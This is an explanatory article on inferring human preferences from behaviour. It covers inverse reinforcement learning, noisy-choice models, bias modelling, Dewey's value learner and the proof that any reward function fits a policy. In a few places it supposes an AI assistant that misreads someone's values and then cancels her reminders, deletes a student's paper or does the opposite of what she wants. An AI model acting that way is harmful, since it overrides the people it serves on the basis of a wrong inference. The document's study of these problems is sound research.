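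It is uncertain how often this happens. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) reports that the same manipulation had very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on the prices of lotteries. *One swallow doesn't make a summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) presents further evidence and warns against trusting the first striking result in any field. In reply, *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2013) argues that the new data are entirely consistent with the original finding and that the replicators misread them. Researchers have confirmed in 36 samples that arbitrary numbers reliably influence estimates of facts, but the results for prices are too mixed to justify saying that most of what people will pay is arbitrary. The point about consistency holds even if only some prices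 are arbitrary, because an observer can't tell from orderly answers which ones are.

### How consistent people are

The largest tests of consistency have used budgets. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi and colleagues asked nearly 1,200 Dutch adults to divide a budget between two accounts 25 times each. Participants knew that only one account would pay out and that each was equally likely to. The exchange rate between the accounts changed every time, so the researchers could check for the kind of contradiction that Samuelson's postulate forbids.

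Each participant's score depended on how far their budgets would have to shrink to remove all the contradictions in their choices, with 1 meaning perfect consistency. In the earlier example of bread and coffee, Ana contradicted herself by spending £14 on a second basket when the first would have cost £12. If we ignore any comparison where the alternative cost more than 12/14 of what she spent, the contradiction just about disappears, so she scores 0.86. The Dutch participants averaged about 0.88, well above what random choices would have produced.

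People's scores also predicted their household wealth. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more of it, even after the researchers allowed for many other differences. This is evidence that consistency matters outside the laboratory. But Choi and colleagues interpret the scores as a measure of how well people make decisions, and someone can make decisions well without having a ranking in advance. A participant who adopted a rule at the first budget, such as always putting the same share of her money into each account, would have scored perfectly. The options were also amounts of money, which are among the easiest things to compare.

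### When people may decline to choose

In nearly all these experiments, people had to pick something, so no result could count against completeness. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend against forced choice for this reason. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl let people leave the choice to chance. Participants compared a bet with unknown odds to a series of bets whose known odds gradually improved. Many left the choice to chance in several consecutive comparisons, although exact indifference could explain only one of those choices.

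This is a laboratory version of the small-improvement argument, and the results here too could have other explanations. Some people may like to randomise, perhaps to avoid regretting a decision.

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti asked people to rank gambles and let them say when they were unable to rank a pair. People's pay depended on preferences that the researchers estimated from all their answers, which gave them a reason to be honest. About 40% said they couldn't rank at least one pair, though they didn't say so often. These gaps were about as common when people knew the odds as when they didn't, so uncertainty about the odds can't be the main cause. When people had to choose, they were more inconsistent and reversed their preferences more often. Some of the answers that other experiments recorded as errors may therefore have come from people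 who had no preference.

### Finding a preference or making one

Researchers have interpreted these findings in two general ways. One is that people have a stable preference ordering, which experiments measure imperfectly. The other is that people construct a preference when asked for one, out of whatever the question brings to mind. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) trace the first view to economics and the second to psychology. They report that most researchers prefer a middle position, in which people construct preferences in unfamiliar situations and come to rely on them later.

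If people have a stable underlying ordering, their mistakes should go in all directions, shrink with practice, and leave the same ranking however they are asked. If people construct their preferences, their answers should lean in a direction that depends on the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic's first results clearly favour construction, since reversals in one direction outnumbered the others by about 14 to one. The experiments with repetition and feedback favour stability. The middle position fits both, but it gives limited help in finding out what a person values. People get almost no practice at choosing between a career and a father, though they get a lot at buying coffee. If Ana's preference will settle only after she has faced the decision twenty times, she doesn't have a settled preference now.

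Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people might construct preferences from reasons and values in three steps. People first evaluate each option by each value that seems relevant. They then commensurate the values, or bring them onto a common scale, as far as they are able and willing. Finally, they decide. Ana can judge that moving is best for her career and staying is best for her father without commensurating the two values. If she then works out how much of one she would give up for the other, she has a ranking. If she can't or won't, she still has to act, perhaps by following a rule, keeping her promise or flipping a coin.

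The account helps explain several of the experiments. Pricing a bet requires people to express odds in dollars, which they do badly because they don't normally need to. Choosing between bets lets them skip that step. People who lack an exchange rate can take one from an irrelevant number, but the number has no effect on comparisons that don't need a rate, such as a better keyboard against a plainer device. Tversky's employer looks at either intelligence or experience, and considers the other only if the first doesn't settle the matter. Because she never combines the two, she can prefer candidate A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though both of her values are sensible.

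None of these experiments tested the account, though, and it is flexible enough to fit many results. To make predictions with it, someone would have to say beforehand which values people will bring together in a given situation and which they will keep apart. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that learning a reward function from people is suitable only for narrow tasks where they are willing to trade their values off against each other. An assistant could learn from Ana's past orders how she balances price against delivery time when the pharmacy buys supplies, but it would learn very little from them about her father.

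## Inferring preferences from behaviour

To learn from Ana's orders how she balances price against delivery time, an assistant has to assume something about how she chooses. If it assumes she always picks the best supplier by her own standards, each order rules out every utility function that ranks another supplier higher. If it assumes she sometimes orders in a hurry and may pick a worse supplier, a single order can't rule out any utility function, but it can make some more probable than others.

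AI researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. It takes a record of choices and a model of how people choose, and looks for reward functions that fit both. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, starting with a reward function and looking for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They suggested using the method to copy skilled behaviour and to find out what a natural system is optimising.

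Ng and Russell used the simplest model of choice, which is that the person chooses optimally. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their main result as a condition on the reward function R. For every action a that the person could have taken,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward in each state, and γ discounts later rewards. P_π and P_a give the probabilities of moving between states under the person's policy π and under the action a. I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward she can expect from each state onwards if she follows her policy. So the condition requires that departing from the policy for one step never increases her expected total.

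A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything a person does, because it makes every action equally good. Many other reward functions also fit the same behaviour, a problem that Ng and Russell called degeneracy. They proposed picking the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but the rule is only a convention, since people often choose between options they find nearly equal.

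### Learning a utility function to maximise

Someone who only wants to copy Ana's ordering can use a wrong reward function, as long as it leads to the same orders. Rohin Shah's post *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a harder task, which is to learn a utility function that captures what people care about, so that an AI system could maximise it and do better for them than they could themselves. Such a system would act in situations that no person has faced, where it would have no human behaviour to copy.

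Shah asks whether a person's utility function can be inferred from her behaviour even in principle, so he assumes unlimited computing power and data. Researchers could put her in any simulated environment, with false memories of her life so far, and watch what she does. A reader objected that different experiences might make her a different person with different values. The simulations would then not all be evidence about one utility function. Shah replied that anyone who believes this has a good reason to think the search for a true human utility function is doomed.

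He also suggested a way to do without one. In theory, an observer could rank every possible course of action, take the best and find a utility function for which it is optimal. This function exists as long as the ranking does. But she would have to know which course of action is best before she could define the function, and she can't learn that from behaviour alone.

### The noisy-choice rule

People don't choose the same way every time, so researchers usually replace optimal choice with a noisy-choice rule. It makes the probability of choosing option A proportional to exp(βu(A)), where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. For two options, this gives

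P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[u(A) − u(B)]))

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking it. The rule is also called Boltzmann rationality, softmax or, for pairs of options, the Bradley–Terry model. Developers of language models use it to fit reward models to raters' comparisons.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the rule from random errors of judgement. On each occasion, the person perceives each option's utility plus a random error, and picks the option that looks higher. If the errors are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, the rule follows exactly. Such errors lead to the wrong choice most often when the options are close in utility, and they don't favour either option. The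 reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found don't fit this pattern, because most went in the same direction.

Suppose a supplier charges Ana £12 extra to deliver two days sooner. The assistant starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that a day is worth £4 to her or that it is worth £8. Fast delivery is then either £4 worse for her than slow delivery or £4 better. If β is 0.25 per pound, she should choose fast delivery 27% of the time if a day is worth £4 and 73% of the time if it is worth £8. She chooses it for four orders out of five. Each fast order multiplies the odds in favour of £8 by 2.7 and the slow order divides them by 2.7, so the final odds are about 20 to 1, a probability of 95%. With a β of 0.025, the same five orders would have raised the probability to only 57%.

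An observer can't work out β from Ana's choices alone. If A is better than B by 1 and β is 2, the rule predicts that she picks A 88% of the time. It predicts the same if A is better by 2 and β is 1, because only the product matters. The same choices could therefore come from a weak preference that she follows carefully or a stronger one that she follows less carefully. Measuring utility in pounds fixes the unit, but an observer still can't tell whether her erratic orders come from haste or from not caring much about the pharmacy's money.

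### Which ambiguities more observation removes

If Ana is equally reliable in all her choices, not knowing β doesn't affect the ranking we infer for her. As with utilities, rescaling or shifting all the rewards together doesn't change what an optimal agent would do. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars.

Other ambiguities matter, but an observer can remove them by watching the agent in more environments. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a spot, x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at y, which is on the way. Moving the walls can show which is true. In one rebuilt maze, the agent prefers y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven, which also gives some idea of how the two rewards compare.

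An experimenter who can design any environment can infer an agent's preferences from relatively few experiments. Amin and Singh's method finds the best and worst states by offering choices between pairs of states. It then places each remaining state between them using gambles like the one that gave staying a utility of 0.7 for Ana. Each experiment can test many states at once and halve the range of possible utilities for each, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

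Rewards inferred from behaviour in a single environment can be very inaccurate. Amin and Singh simulated an agent on 10-by-10 grids where one state was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best single-grid method they tried typically got some state's reward wrong by more than 5. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied agents that deliberately keep their behaviour somewhat random. They also found that perfect information about optimal behaviour isn't enough to identify the reward, but that it helps to see the agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount rates.

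*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that some of the remaining ambiguity may not matter for a given purpose. Predicting what the agent will do in the original maze doesn't require knowing whether it likes y, but building it a better maze does.

All these results assume that the agent chooses optimally, or errs in a way the observer knows about. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. She may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Watching her write ten more papers won't settle this if she could have misjudged those as well. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that even unlimited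 data can't separate a person's mistakes from their rewards without some assumption about the mistakes.

### What a wrong model of choice does

Suppose Ana has to fill in her tax return. It takes 10 units of effort on the day she does it and brings her 18 units of relief the day after. Like many people, she discounts the future hyperbolically. In a simple version of this, she divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d.

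- Doing it today: −10 + 18/2 = −1
- Doing it tomorrow: −10/2 + 18/3 = +1

So she puts it off, intending to do it tomorrow, and tomorrow she makes the same calculation. With a β of 1.1, the noisy-choice rule predicts that she puts it off nine days in ten. Without discounting, the return would be worth 8 to her, and she thinks she ought to get it done.

An observer who uses the same β but doesn't know about the discounting will conclude that putting it off is better for her by 2. Another year of watching would make him more certain of this mistake. If he built an assistant to maximise the utility function he inferred, it might cancel her reminders.

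His model would also do well in a test, because it predicts exactly how often she delays. Steinhardt and Evans warn that although machine learning is good at predicting what it can observe, this is much weaker evidence that it has inferred the unobserved part correctly. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) shows that observers can make similar errors about people who decide partly with a fast, automatic system and partly with a slow, deliberate one. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the models researchers use most are all far simpler than the real relationship between people's preferences and behaviour.

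A bias can even help an observer who knows about it to infer someone's preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the rewards nearby, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from her choice. An optimist risks falling in and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one is larger. But an observer who didn't know she was an optimist might conclude that she didn't mind falling in.

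### Modelling biases and learning them

One remedy is to include the bias in the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that evaluates combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount rates and noise, along with whether the person foresees her own temptations. In one example, a woman heads for a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had simply wanted doughnuts, she could have gone to a nearer branch, so she probably set out for the cafe and gave in to temptation. Another woman takes a longer route that avoids the shop, which suggests that she expected to be tempted.

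In another example, someone goes to the doughnut shop twice and the cafe once. A model that doesn't include temptation would conclude that she prefers doughnuts. The program gave only a 59% probability that she prefers the cafe. That figure rises if the program initially treats very noisy behaviour as less likely, so it depends partly on an assumption that three visits can't test.

Evans and colleagues also showed the two walks to 120 people, who had already seen evidence that the walker liked the cafe. They rated most highly the explanations in which she gave in to temptation or avoided it, so the program's inferences are similar to people's. This doesn't show that either set of inferences is correct, because the walkers were imaginary and had no real preferences to check them against.

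Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and assuming the wrong one can do harm. An observer who blamed the student's lateness on hyperbolic discounting might decide that she enjoys writing through the night. Shah and colleagues remark that nobody would want an AI system to delete her paper so that she could enjoy writing it again.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data instead. They trained a neural network to imitate the planner, the process that turns a person's rewards into behaviour, using 8,000 examples from small simulated mazes. The 12 types of simulated person they tested included optimal, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident and temptation-prone planners, each with and without noise. They then measured what percentage of the maximum true reward someone would earn by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards.

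| What the method assumed or learned | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed that the person chooses optimally | 67.0% |
| Assumed the noisy-choice rule | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner from 7,000 mazes with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned planner and rewards together, starting from nothing | 2.6% |

On average, learning the planner beat assuming a wrong one, but most of the advantage came from handling noise rather than bias. The method that assumed the simulated people were optimal scored 83–88% when they were biased but not noisy, about as well as learning, and only 8.5% when they were noisy but unbiased. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased person who eventually reaches the best spot in the maze still reveals where it is. That wouldn't help with Ana's tax return, because she rarely gets round to it.

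The neural network also introduced errors. For optimal people, the two learning methods scored about 87% and 86%, while an exact planner scored 98.1%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Better networks might fix this, but the last row of the table shows a more basic problem. The method learned almost nothing about what people wanted without known rewards or a starting assumption that they were roughly competent.

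### Attention and other evidence

The noisy-choice rule normally gives a person a single β for all her choices. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, lets it vary from one comparison to the next, depending on how much attention the person pays to what matters:

log[P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = η + β[u(A) − u(B)]

Raters sometimes pick an option for reasons other than preferring its content, such as its length or position. If raters split evenly between two answers about a drug, the answers may be equally good, or one may contain a dangerous error that few raters notice. The usual model of rater choices treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

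This can put the fitted ranking in the wrong order. Suppose that, after careful thought, raters would score three answers A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0. B's advantage over C is obvious, and they choose B 88% of the time. A's advantages are harder to see, so they choose it over each of the others only 60% of the time. The majority is right about every pair. But if raters compare each pair equally often, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A only 60%, so the fitted scores rank B first.

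Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Xing proves that any set of rewards fits the data if η can take a suitable value for each pair. Even when η is zero and the observer knows β, the number of comparisons needed to tell which option is better roughly quadruples when attention halves.

Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. The analysis used 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots, after excluding ties and rarely compared pairs. About 4.2% of the variation in the results was circular, meaning that no single set of scores could reproduce it, compared with the 2.5% that chance would produce on average. The difference is statistically significant, but falls just short of significance if ties count as half a win for each side. The votes also come from many people asking different questions, which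 could produce circular results without any lapse of attention.

Response times may help to show whether two options are close or differ in a way the choice doesn't reveal. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close, and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The response time revealed a little about the size of the difference, while a single choice revealed almost nothing. Hesitation about values is harder to interpret. Ana might think about the job offer for a week because her options are close, or because she finds one of them painful to consider.

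Another way to get more evidence is to ask about each value separately. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, warn that rewards learned from behaviour may distinguish the best behaviour from the rest but fail to rank the rest. In their method, a person says which of two courses of action is better by each value and which they prefer overall. The method then learns a reward function for each value and the weights that best explain the overall preferences. Ana could say that moving is better for her career and staying is better for her father, which her choice alone could not show. But the method assumes that a weighted sum of her values determines her preferences. It also lets her say that two options are equal, but not that they are incomparable.

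## How the prior decides what a value learner aims at

An assistant that infers Ana's values from her choices must start with a list of things she might value and a probability for each. If two hypotheses about her preferred delivery times predict different orders, seeing enough of her orders will correct a bad starting probability. But some hypotheses predict exactly the same behaviour, so what the assistant does for her depends on the starting probabilities, however long it watches.

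### A pool of utility functions

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, described how a machine could act on such a list. He argued that agents built by reinforcement learning would often work at cross-purposes to people, who don't want rewards maximised for their own sake. His alternative, the value learner, can learn and maximise any utility function, as long as its designers specify what counts as evidence about that function. They give it "a pool of possible utility functions", in a phrase that LessWrong's *Value Learning* quotes, and a rule that assigns each function a probability in light of everything the machine has done and observed. The machine then takes the action a that maximises

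Σₕ P(h | past, a) × Σᵤ P(u | h) u(h)

Here h is a complete history of the machine's actions and observations, and P(h | past, a) is the probability of that history if the machine takes action a now. P(u | h) is the probability that u is the right utility function given that history, and u(h) is the score u assigns to h. The inner sum averages over the pool of utility functions, and the outer sum averages over possible histories.

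The machine can learn from experience to forecast what will happen, but the designers have to supply the pool, the scale of each function in it and the rule for P(u | h). If they use Bayes's theorem, that rule consists of a prior over the functions and a model of how a person with each function would behave.

The formula scores a history with the probabilities the machine will have at the end of it, not the ones it has now. *Value learners and wireheading* explains why with a drone that is bringing a sandwich to someone who is equally likely to be at home or at work. The drone can find out where she is before it sets off. If a correct delivery is worth 1 and finding out subtracts 0.1, then finding out and delivering correctly is worth 0.9 by the utility function the drone will then have. By its present average, which gives each address half the weight, the same result is worth only 0.4, and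 going straight to either address is worth 0.5. A drone that used its present average would therefore never choose to find out.

### Cake or fruit

Suppose a machine serves lunch to a woman who has always chosen cake. It has two hypotheses: she wants cake, or she wants to be healthy but is too weak-willed to refuse cake. The table shows the value of each lunch under each hypothesis, and the average across the hypotheses for each of two priors.

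| Lunch | If she wants cake | If she wants health | Average at 80:20 for cake | Average at 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Fruit | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

A machine that starts at 80:20 serves cake, and one that starts at 50:50 serves fruit. Both hypotheses predict that she takes the cake every time, so seeing her do it ten thousand times doesn't change either machine's odds.

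Evidence can outweigh the prior when the hypotheses predict different behaviour. Suppose someone who wants cake takes it 90% of the time, and someone who wants fruit takes cake by mistake 30% of the time. Each slice a person takes then triples the odds that she wants cake. After ten slices, a designer who began at 99 to 1 against cake would be at almost 600 to 1 in favour. A designer who began at 99 to 1 in favour would also conclude that she wants cake.

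The scale matters as much as the prior. If we multiply the health function by 2.5, it still describes the same preferences, including preferences between gambles, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't fix the unit. But fruit is now worth 5 to a woman who wants health, so at 80:20 it averages 1.0 against 0.8 for cake, and the machine serves fruit. Nothing she does could show which scale is right, because each function describes a different person she might be, and she is only one of them. Designers could rescale every function to run from 0 to 1, but that is also a choice, since it assumes that lunch matters equally to her under both hypotheses.

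Watching her outside the lunch queue may help. If she asks a friend to hide the cake, that seems to be evidence that she values health, much as avoiding the doughnut shop was for the walker in the experiment by Evans and colleagues. But the observer can only draw that conclusion by assuming that people hide things from themselves to avoid giving in. She might instead want cake and enjoy making a show of restraint.

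### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that rival explanations like this are always available. In their setup, the observer knows the person's whole policy π and how her environment works, which is as much behavioural evidence as anyone could have. He only has to split π into a reward function R and a planner p, and a pair fits if p(R) = π.

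For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces the same policy whatever reward function it receives. With that planner, a woman who always takes cake could want cake, health or a broken leg. The proof is trivial because the definition of a planner doesn't require it to be any good at getting what the person wants.

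The consequences for Bayesian learning are less trivial. To update on someone's policy, an observer needs the probability of that policy given each reward function:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The last term is the prior over planners. Until the observer chooses that prior, the behaviour isn't evidence for one reward function over another. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of the gap between "is" and "ought", which they trace to David Hume.

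Even an observer who knows the planner faces some ambiguity, but of a milder kind. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how economists and AI researchers infer rewards from behaviour. Without prior restrictions on the rewards, both can identify only a family of functions,

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ φ(s′)P(s′|s,a) − φ(s)

where s is the current state, s′ the next one, γ the discount on later rewards and φ any assignment of numbers to states. The extra terms amount to a bonus for entering a state, which the person pays back on leaving it, so they don't change which policy is best. A machine acting in the same environment could use any member of the family. If the planner is unknown, the reward functions that fit include opposites.

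Researchers can also fix the reward and infer something else, such as a person's beliefs. In one of the paper's examples, a player who is serving gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. Treating this reward as known makes it easier to identify what the player believes about the chances.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how an observer can infer the preferences of a person who is still learning to get what she wants, and shows how much his conclusions depend on what he assumes about her. Suppose he assumes only that she has no regret in the long run, meaning that her average shortfall from the best she could have done shrinks towards zero. In general, he can then infer which action she prefers in each state, but nothing about how she ranks the rest. If he assumes instead that she follows the noisy-choice rule, he can limit his error about the rewards,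 and the limit depends on how often she visits each state. But she could follow that rule exactly only if she knew the value of every action perfectly, so it is a poor model of someone with limited abilities.

Armstrong and Mindermann also ask how badly a machine could do if it doesn't know the reward function. The regret of a policy is the reward it loses compared with the best policy. They report a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, for every policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. Suppose a machine has to serve either cake or fruit, and rewards run from −1 to 1. The largest possible regret is 2, and a machine that always serves cake could lose that much. If it tosses a coin instead, its average regret is at most 1, and no other policy has a lower maximum.

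The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a machine will usually do this badly. If the prior makes it unlikely that she hates what she chooses, the expected loss could be small. Designers could also avoid probabilities by minimising the largest possible regret. Under the two hypotheses about lunch, that is 2 for cake and 1 for fruit, so the machine would serve fruit. But the result depends on how the reward functions are scaled and which ones are in the pool. If the pool contains every reward function, a machine following this rule can do no better than flip the coin.

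### Why the simplest explanation may be absurd

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this principle would let the observer identify the right planner and reward function. They measured the complexity of each such pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. A simplicity prior assigns lower probability to pairs that need longer programs, usually halving the probability for each extra bit.

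They found three absurd pairs that fit every policy:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the woman | What a machine maximising the reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces her policy whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing | Anything at all |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she would do, 0 for anything else | She wants only to do exactly what she does | Keep her doing it |
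| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she would do, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does | Stop her doing it |

To see why these pairs are simple, suppose the shortest program for a pair that fits her is a million bits long. Running its planner on its reward function gives her policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into any pair in the table. The planner that looks for the highest reward, for example, is a loop that compares numbers. If the extra lines take 100 bits, no pair in the table needs more than 1,000,100 bits.

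A similar argument applies to a reward function and its opposite. If we start with a sensible planner and reward function, then reverse the sign of every reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of the reward function it is given, the two changes cancel out. The new pair fits the same behaviour and is about as simple as the old one.

These results are weaker than they sound, because the prior could still select the sensible pair over everything in the table if that pair were the shortest. Under a prior that halves with every bit, a difference of a hundred bits would make the longer pair about 10³⁰ times less probable, even though a hundred bits is a tiny fraction of a million. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need the further claim that the sensible pair is not close to the shortest, which they label a conjecture.

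| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any policy, given some planner | Proved |
| The three absurd pairs fit any policy | Proved |
| The absurd pairs are close to the shortest | Proved for programming languages that can express the extra lines briefly |
| A pair and its opposite are about equally simple | Proved for the same languages |
| The sensible pair is not close to the shortest | Argued |

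The choice of language matters because somebody could invent one in which "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. The lengths of programs in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. This seems a minor weakness, since any language people actually use can express a loop and a minus sign briefly.

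### Is the sensible explanation complicated?

Armstrong and Mindermann give three arguments for the conjecture. One is that a sensible pair contains a lot of information about mistakes. In Ariely and colleagues' experiment, social security numbers influenced what students would pay. A sensible pair has to specify how strong that influence is for each person and product, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The absurd pairs contain no such information, since they imply that a person either never makes a mistake or makes one at every step.

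But any program that reproduces the students' behaviour must generate these effects, so the policy may already contain much of the information. A defender of the conjecture can answer that the pair also has to label the effects, counting the influence of the number as a mistake but not the willingness to pay more for better chocolate. If no short program can derive those labels from the policy, they make the sensible pair longer.

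The evidence that people disagree about the labels is more persuasive. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Joan Miller's finding that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In an experiment by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A description of Ana's planner would therefore also contain information about whoever wrote it, which her behaviour can't supply.

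They also point out that philosophers and economists have long tried and failed to find a simple way to infer values from behaviour. This is weak evidence, as they partly concede, because a short program can be hard to find. A better reason to believe the conjecture may be that human brains probably don't consist of a reward function and a planner. If habits, moods and reflexes produce Ana's behaviour directly, the shortest program for it will have some other structure, and any division into values and mistakes will have to be added to it.

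Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if the measure also counts running time, the pair with zero reward survives, and so do the other two if planners can take programs as inputs. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each absurd pair has one very simple part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixture in which the woman is indifferent in half of all situations and perfectly satisfied in the rest.

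Many writers have argued that human values are complex, in the sense that no short description captures them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Marvin Minsky, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky among others. Even so, a simplicity prior would barely favor dropping Ana's father from her values and keeping only her salary, because a program that predicts her choices has to mention him somewhere. It can list his company among the things she wants, or it can represent her as wanting money and thinking badly whenever he is involved. Moving him from one part of the program to the other hardly changes its length. An observer using this prior can therefore conclude that her father affects her choices, but can't tell whether he is one of her values or one of her biases.

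If a physicist adds two minus signs that cancel out, her theory makes the same predictions and nobody is worse off. But a value learner takes the reward function out of the pair and maximises it, so its sign matters a great deal. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* makes a related distinction. In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", we treat something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it, while in the "preference stance" we want to know what people prefer so that we can satisfy those preferences. Accurate predictions justify the first stance but not the second.

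There are also doubts about simplicity as a guide to action in general. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) finds no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more often true, and examines whether choosing them leads to good decisions. It quotes Sterkenburg's defence of simplicity, which is based on machine learning theory and doesn't assume the truth is simple. That defence may justify simplicity for learning to predict, but the observer who sees Ana's whole policy can already predict her perfectly.

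Dewey's learner is less fragile than one that acts only on the most probable pair. The reward function that is zero everywhere adds nothing to the average, so it never changes the machine's choice. Opposite reward functions partly cancel out. If a reward function R has a 60% probability and its opposite 40%, the average is 0.2R, and the machine acts as if it were certain of R. Designers therefore need the probabilities to favor the right reward function only slightly over its opposite. But if the probabilities favored the opposite by the same amount, the machine would do the opposite of what the person wants, and simplicity gives little reason to expect one case rather than the other.

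### Assuming what counts as a mistake

People constantly judge one another's preferences, and they often agree. Because their theorem applies to people as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They suggest looking for the smallest set of assumptions that would let a machine infer the rest from data.

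A few such assumptions can make a large difference. Shah and colleagues trained a network to learn planners and rewards together, and it made almost no progress until they initialized it with the assumption that people are roughly competent. That assumption also excludes the case of the woman who hates everything she does.

In the lunch example, designers might assume that what she says when she isn't hungry is better evidence than what she takes when she is. Suppose she says on Sunday that she wants to eat healthily, and they judge that she is four times as likely to say this if she wants health as she would be if she wanted cake. The odds go from 80:20 in favour of cake to 50:50, and the machine starts serving fruit. But the designers chose the figure of four. Her statement is part of her policy, and under a different planner, it could be something she says to please her doctor. The designers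 still have to choose a prior, but now it is about when she means what she says rather than whether she wants cake. This is still progress, because people can discuss that question in general and apply the answer to many cases.

Values might also be evidence about other values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that human values have a rational structure that generates some of them from others, and that a machine could use this structure to infer values it has no behavioural evidence for. Someone who values her health and believes swimming is good for her will probably value swimming. This structure would count against hypotheses in which a person's wants are a random collection. But it wouldn't distinguish a set of values from its opposite, because someone who hated her health would have the same kind of reason to hate swimming. A machine would still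 need an assumption to determine which set a person holds.

### Making good use of limited thought

A more ambitious proposal derives the planner from a theory of why people make mistakes. Thinking takes time and effort, so a person who thought through every decision would do worse than one who used shortcuts. In theories of resource rationality, people choose the way of thinking m that maximises

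expected utility of the resulting choice − cost of m

Suppose Ana always orders gloves from the same supplier. Comparing prices would save her £6 per order on average but take twenty minutes, which she values at £10. It therefore makes sense for her not to compare, and an assistant that uses this model need not conclude that she likes the supplier.

This model excludes more than the simplicity prior does. Searching carefully for the worst option wastes thought, so a planner that pursues the reverse of her reward function becomes very improbable. This distinguishes a reward function from its opposite. But the model doesn't exclude the possibility that she wants only to do exactly what she does, because succeeding at that would take hardly any thought.

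The designers also have to specify how much weight to give the time and effort of thinking. If comparing prices would save £40 instead of £6, either Ana's time is worth far more than £10 or she likes the supplier, and the assistant can't tell which from her orders alone. The woman at lunch may take cake because she wants it, or because resisting it takes more effort than her health is worth to her at noon. A designer will infer that she values health if they give the effort of resisting a lot of weight, and that she doesn't if they give it little.

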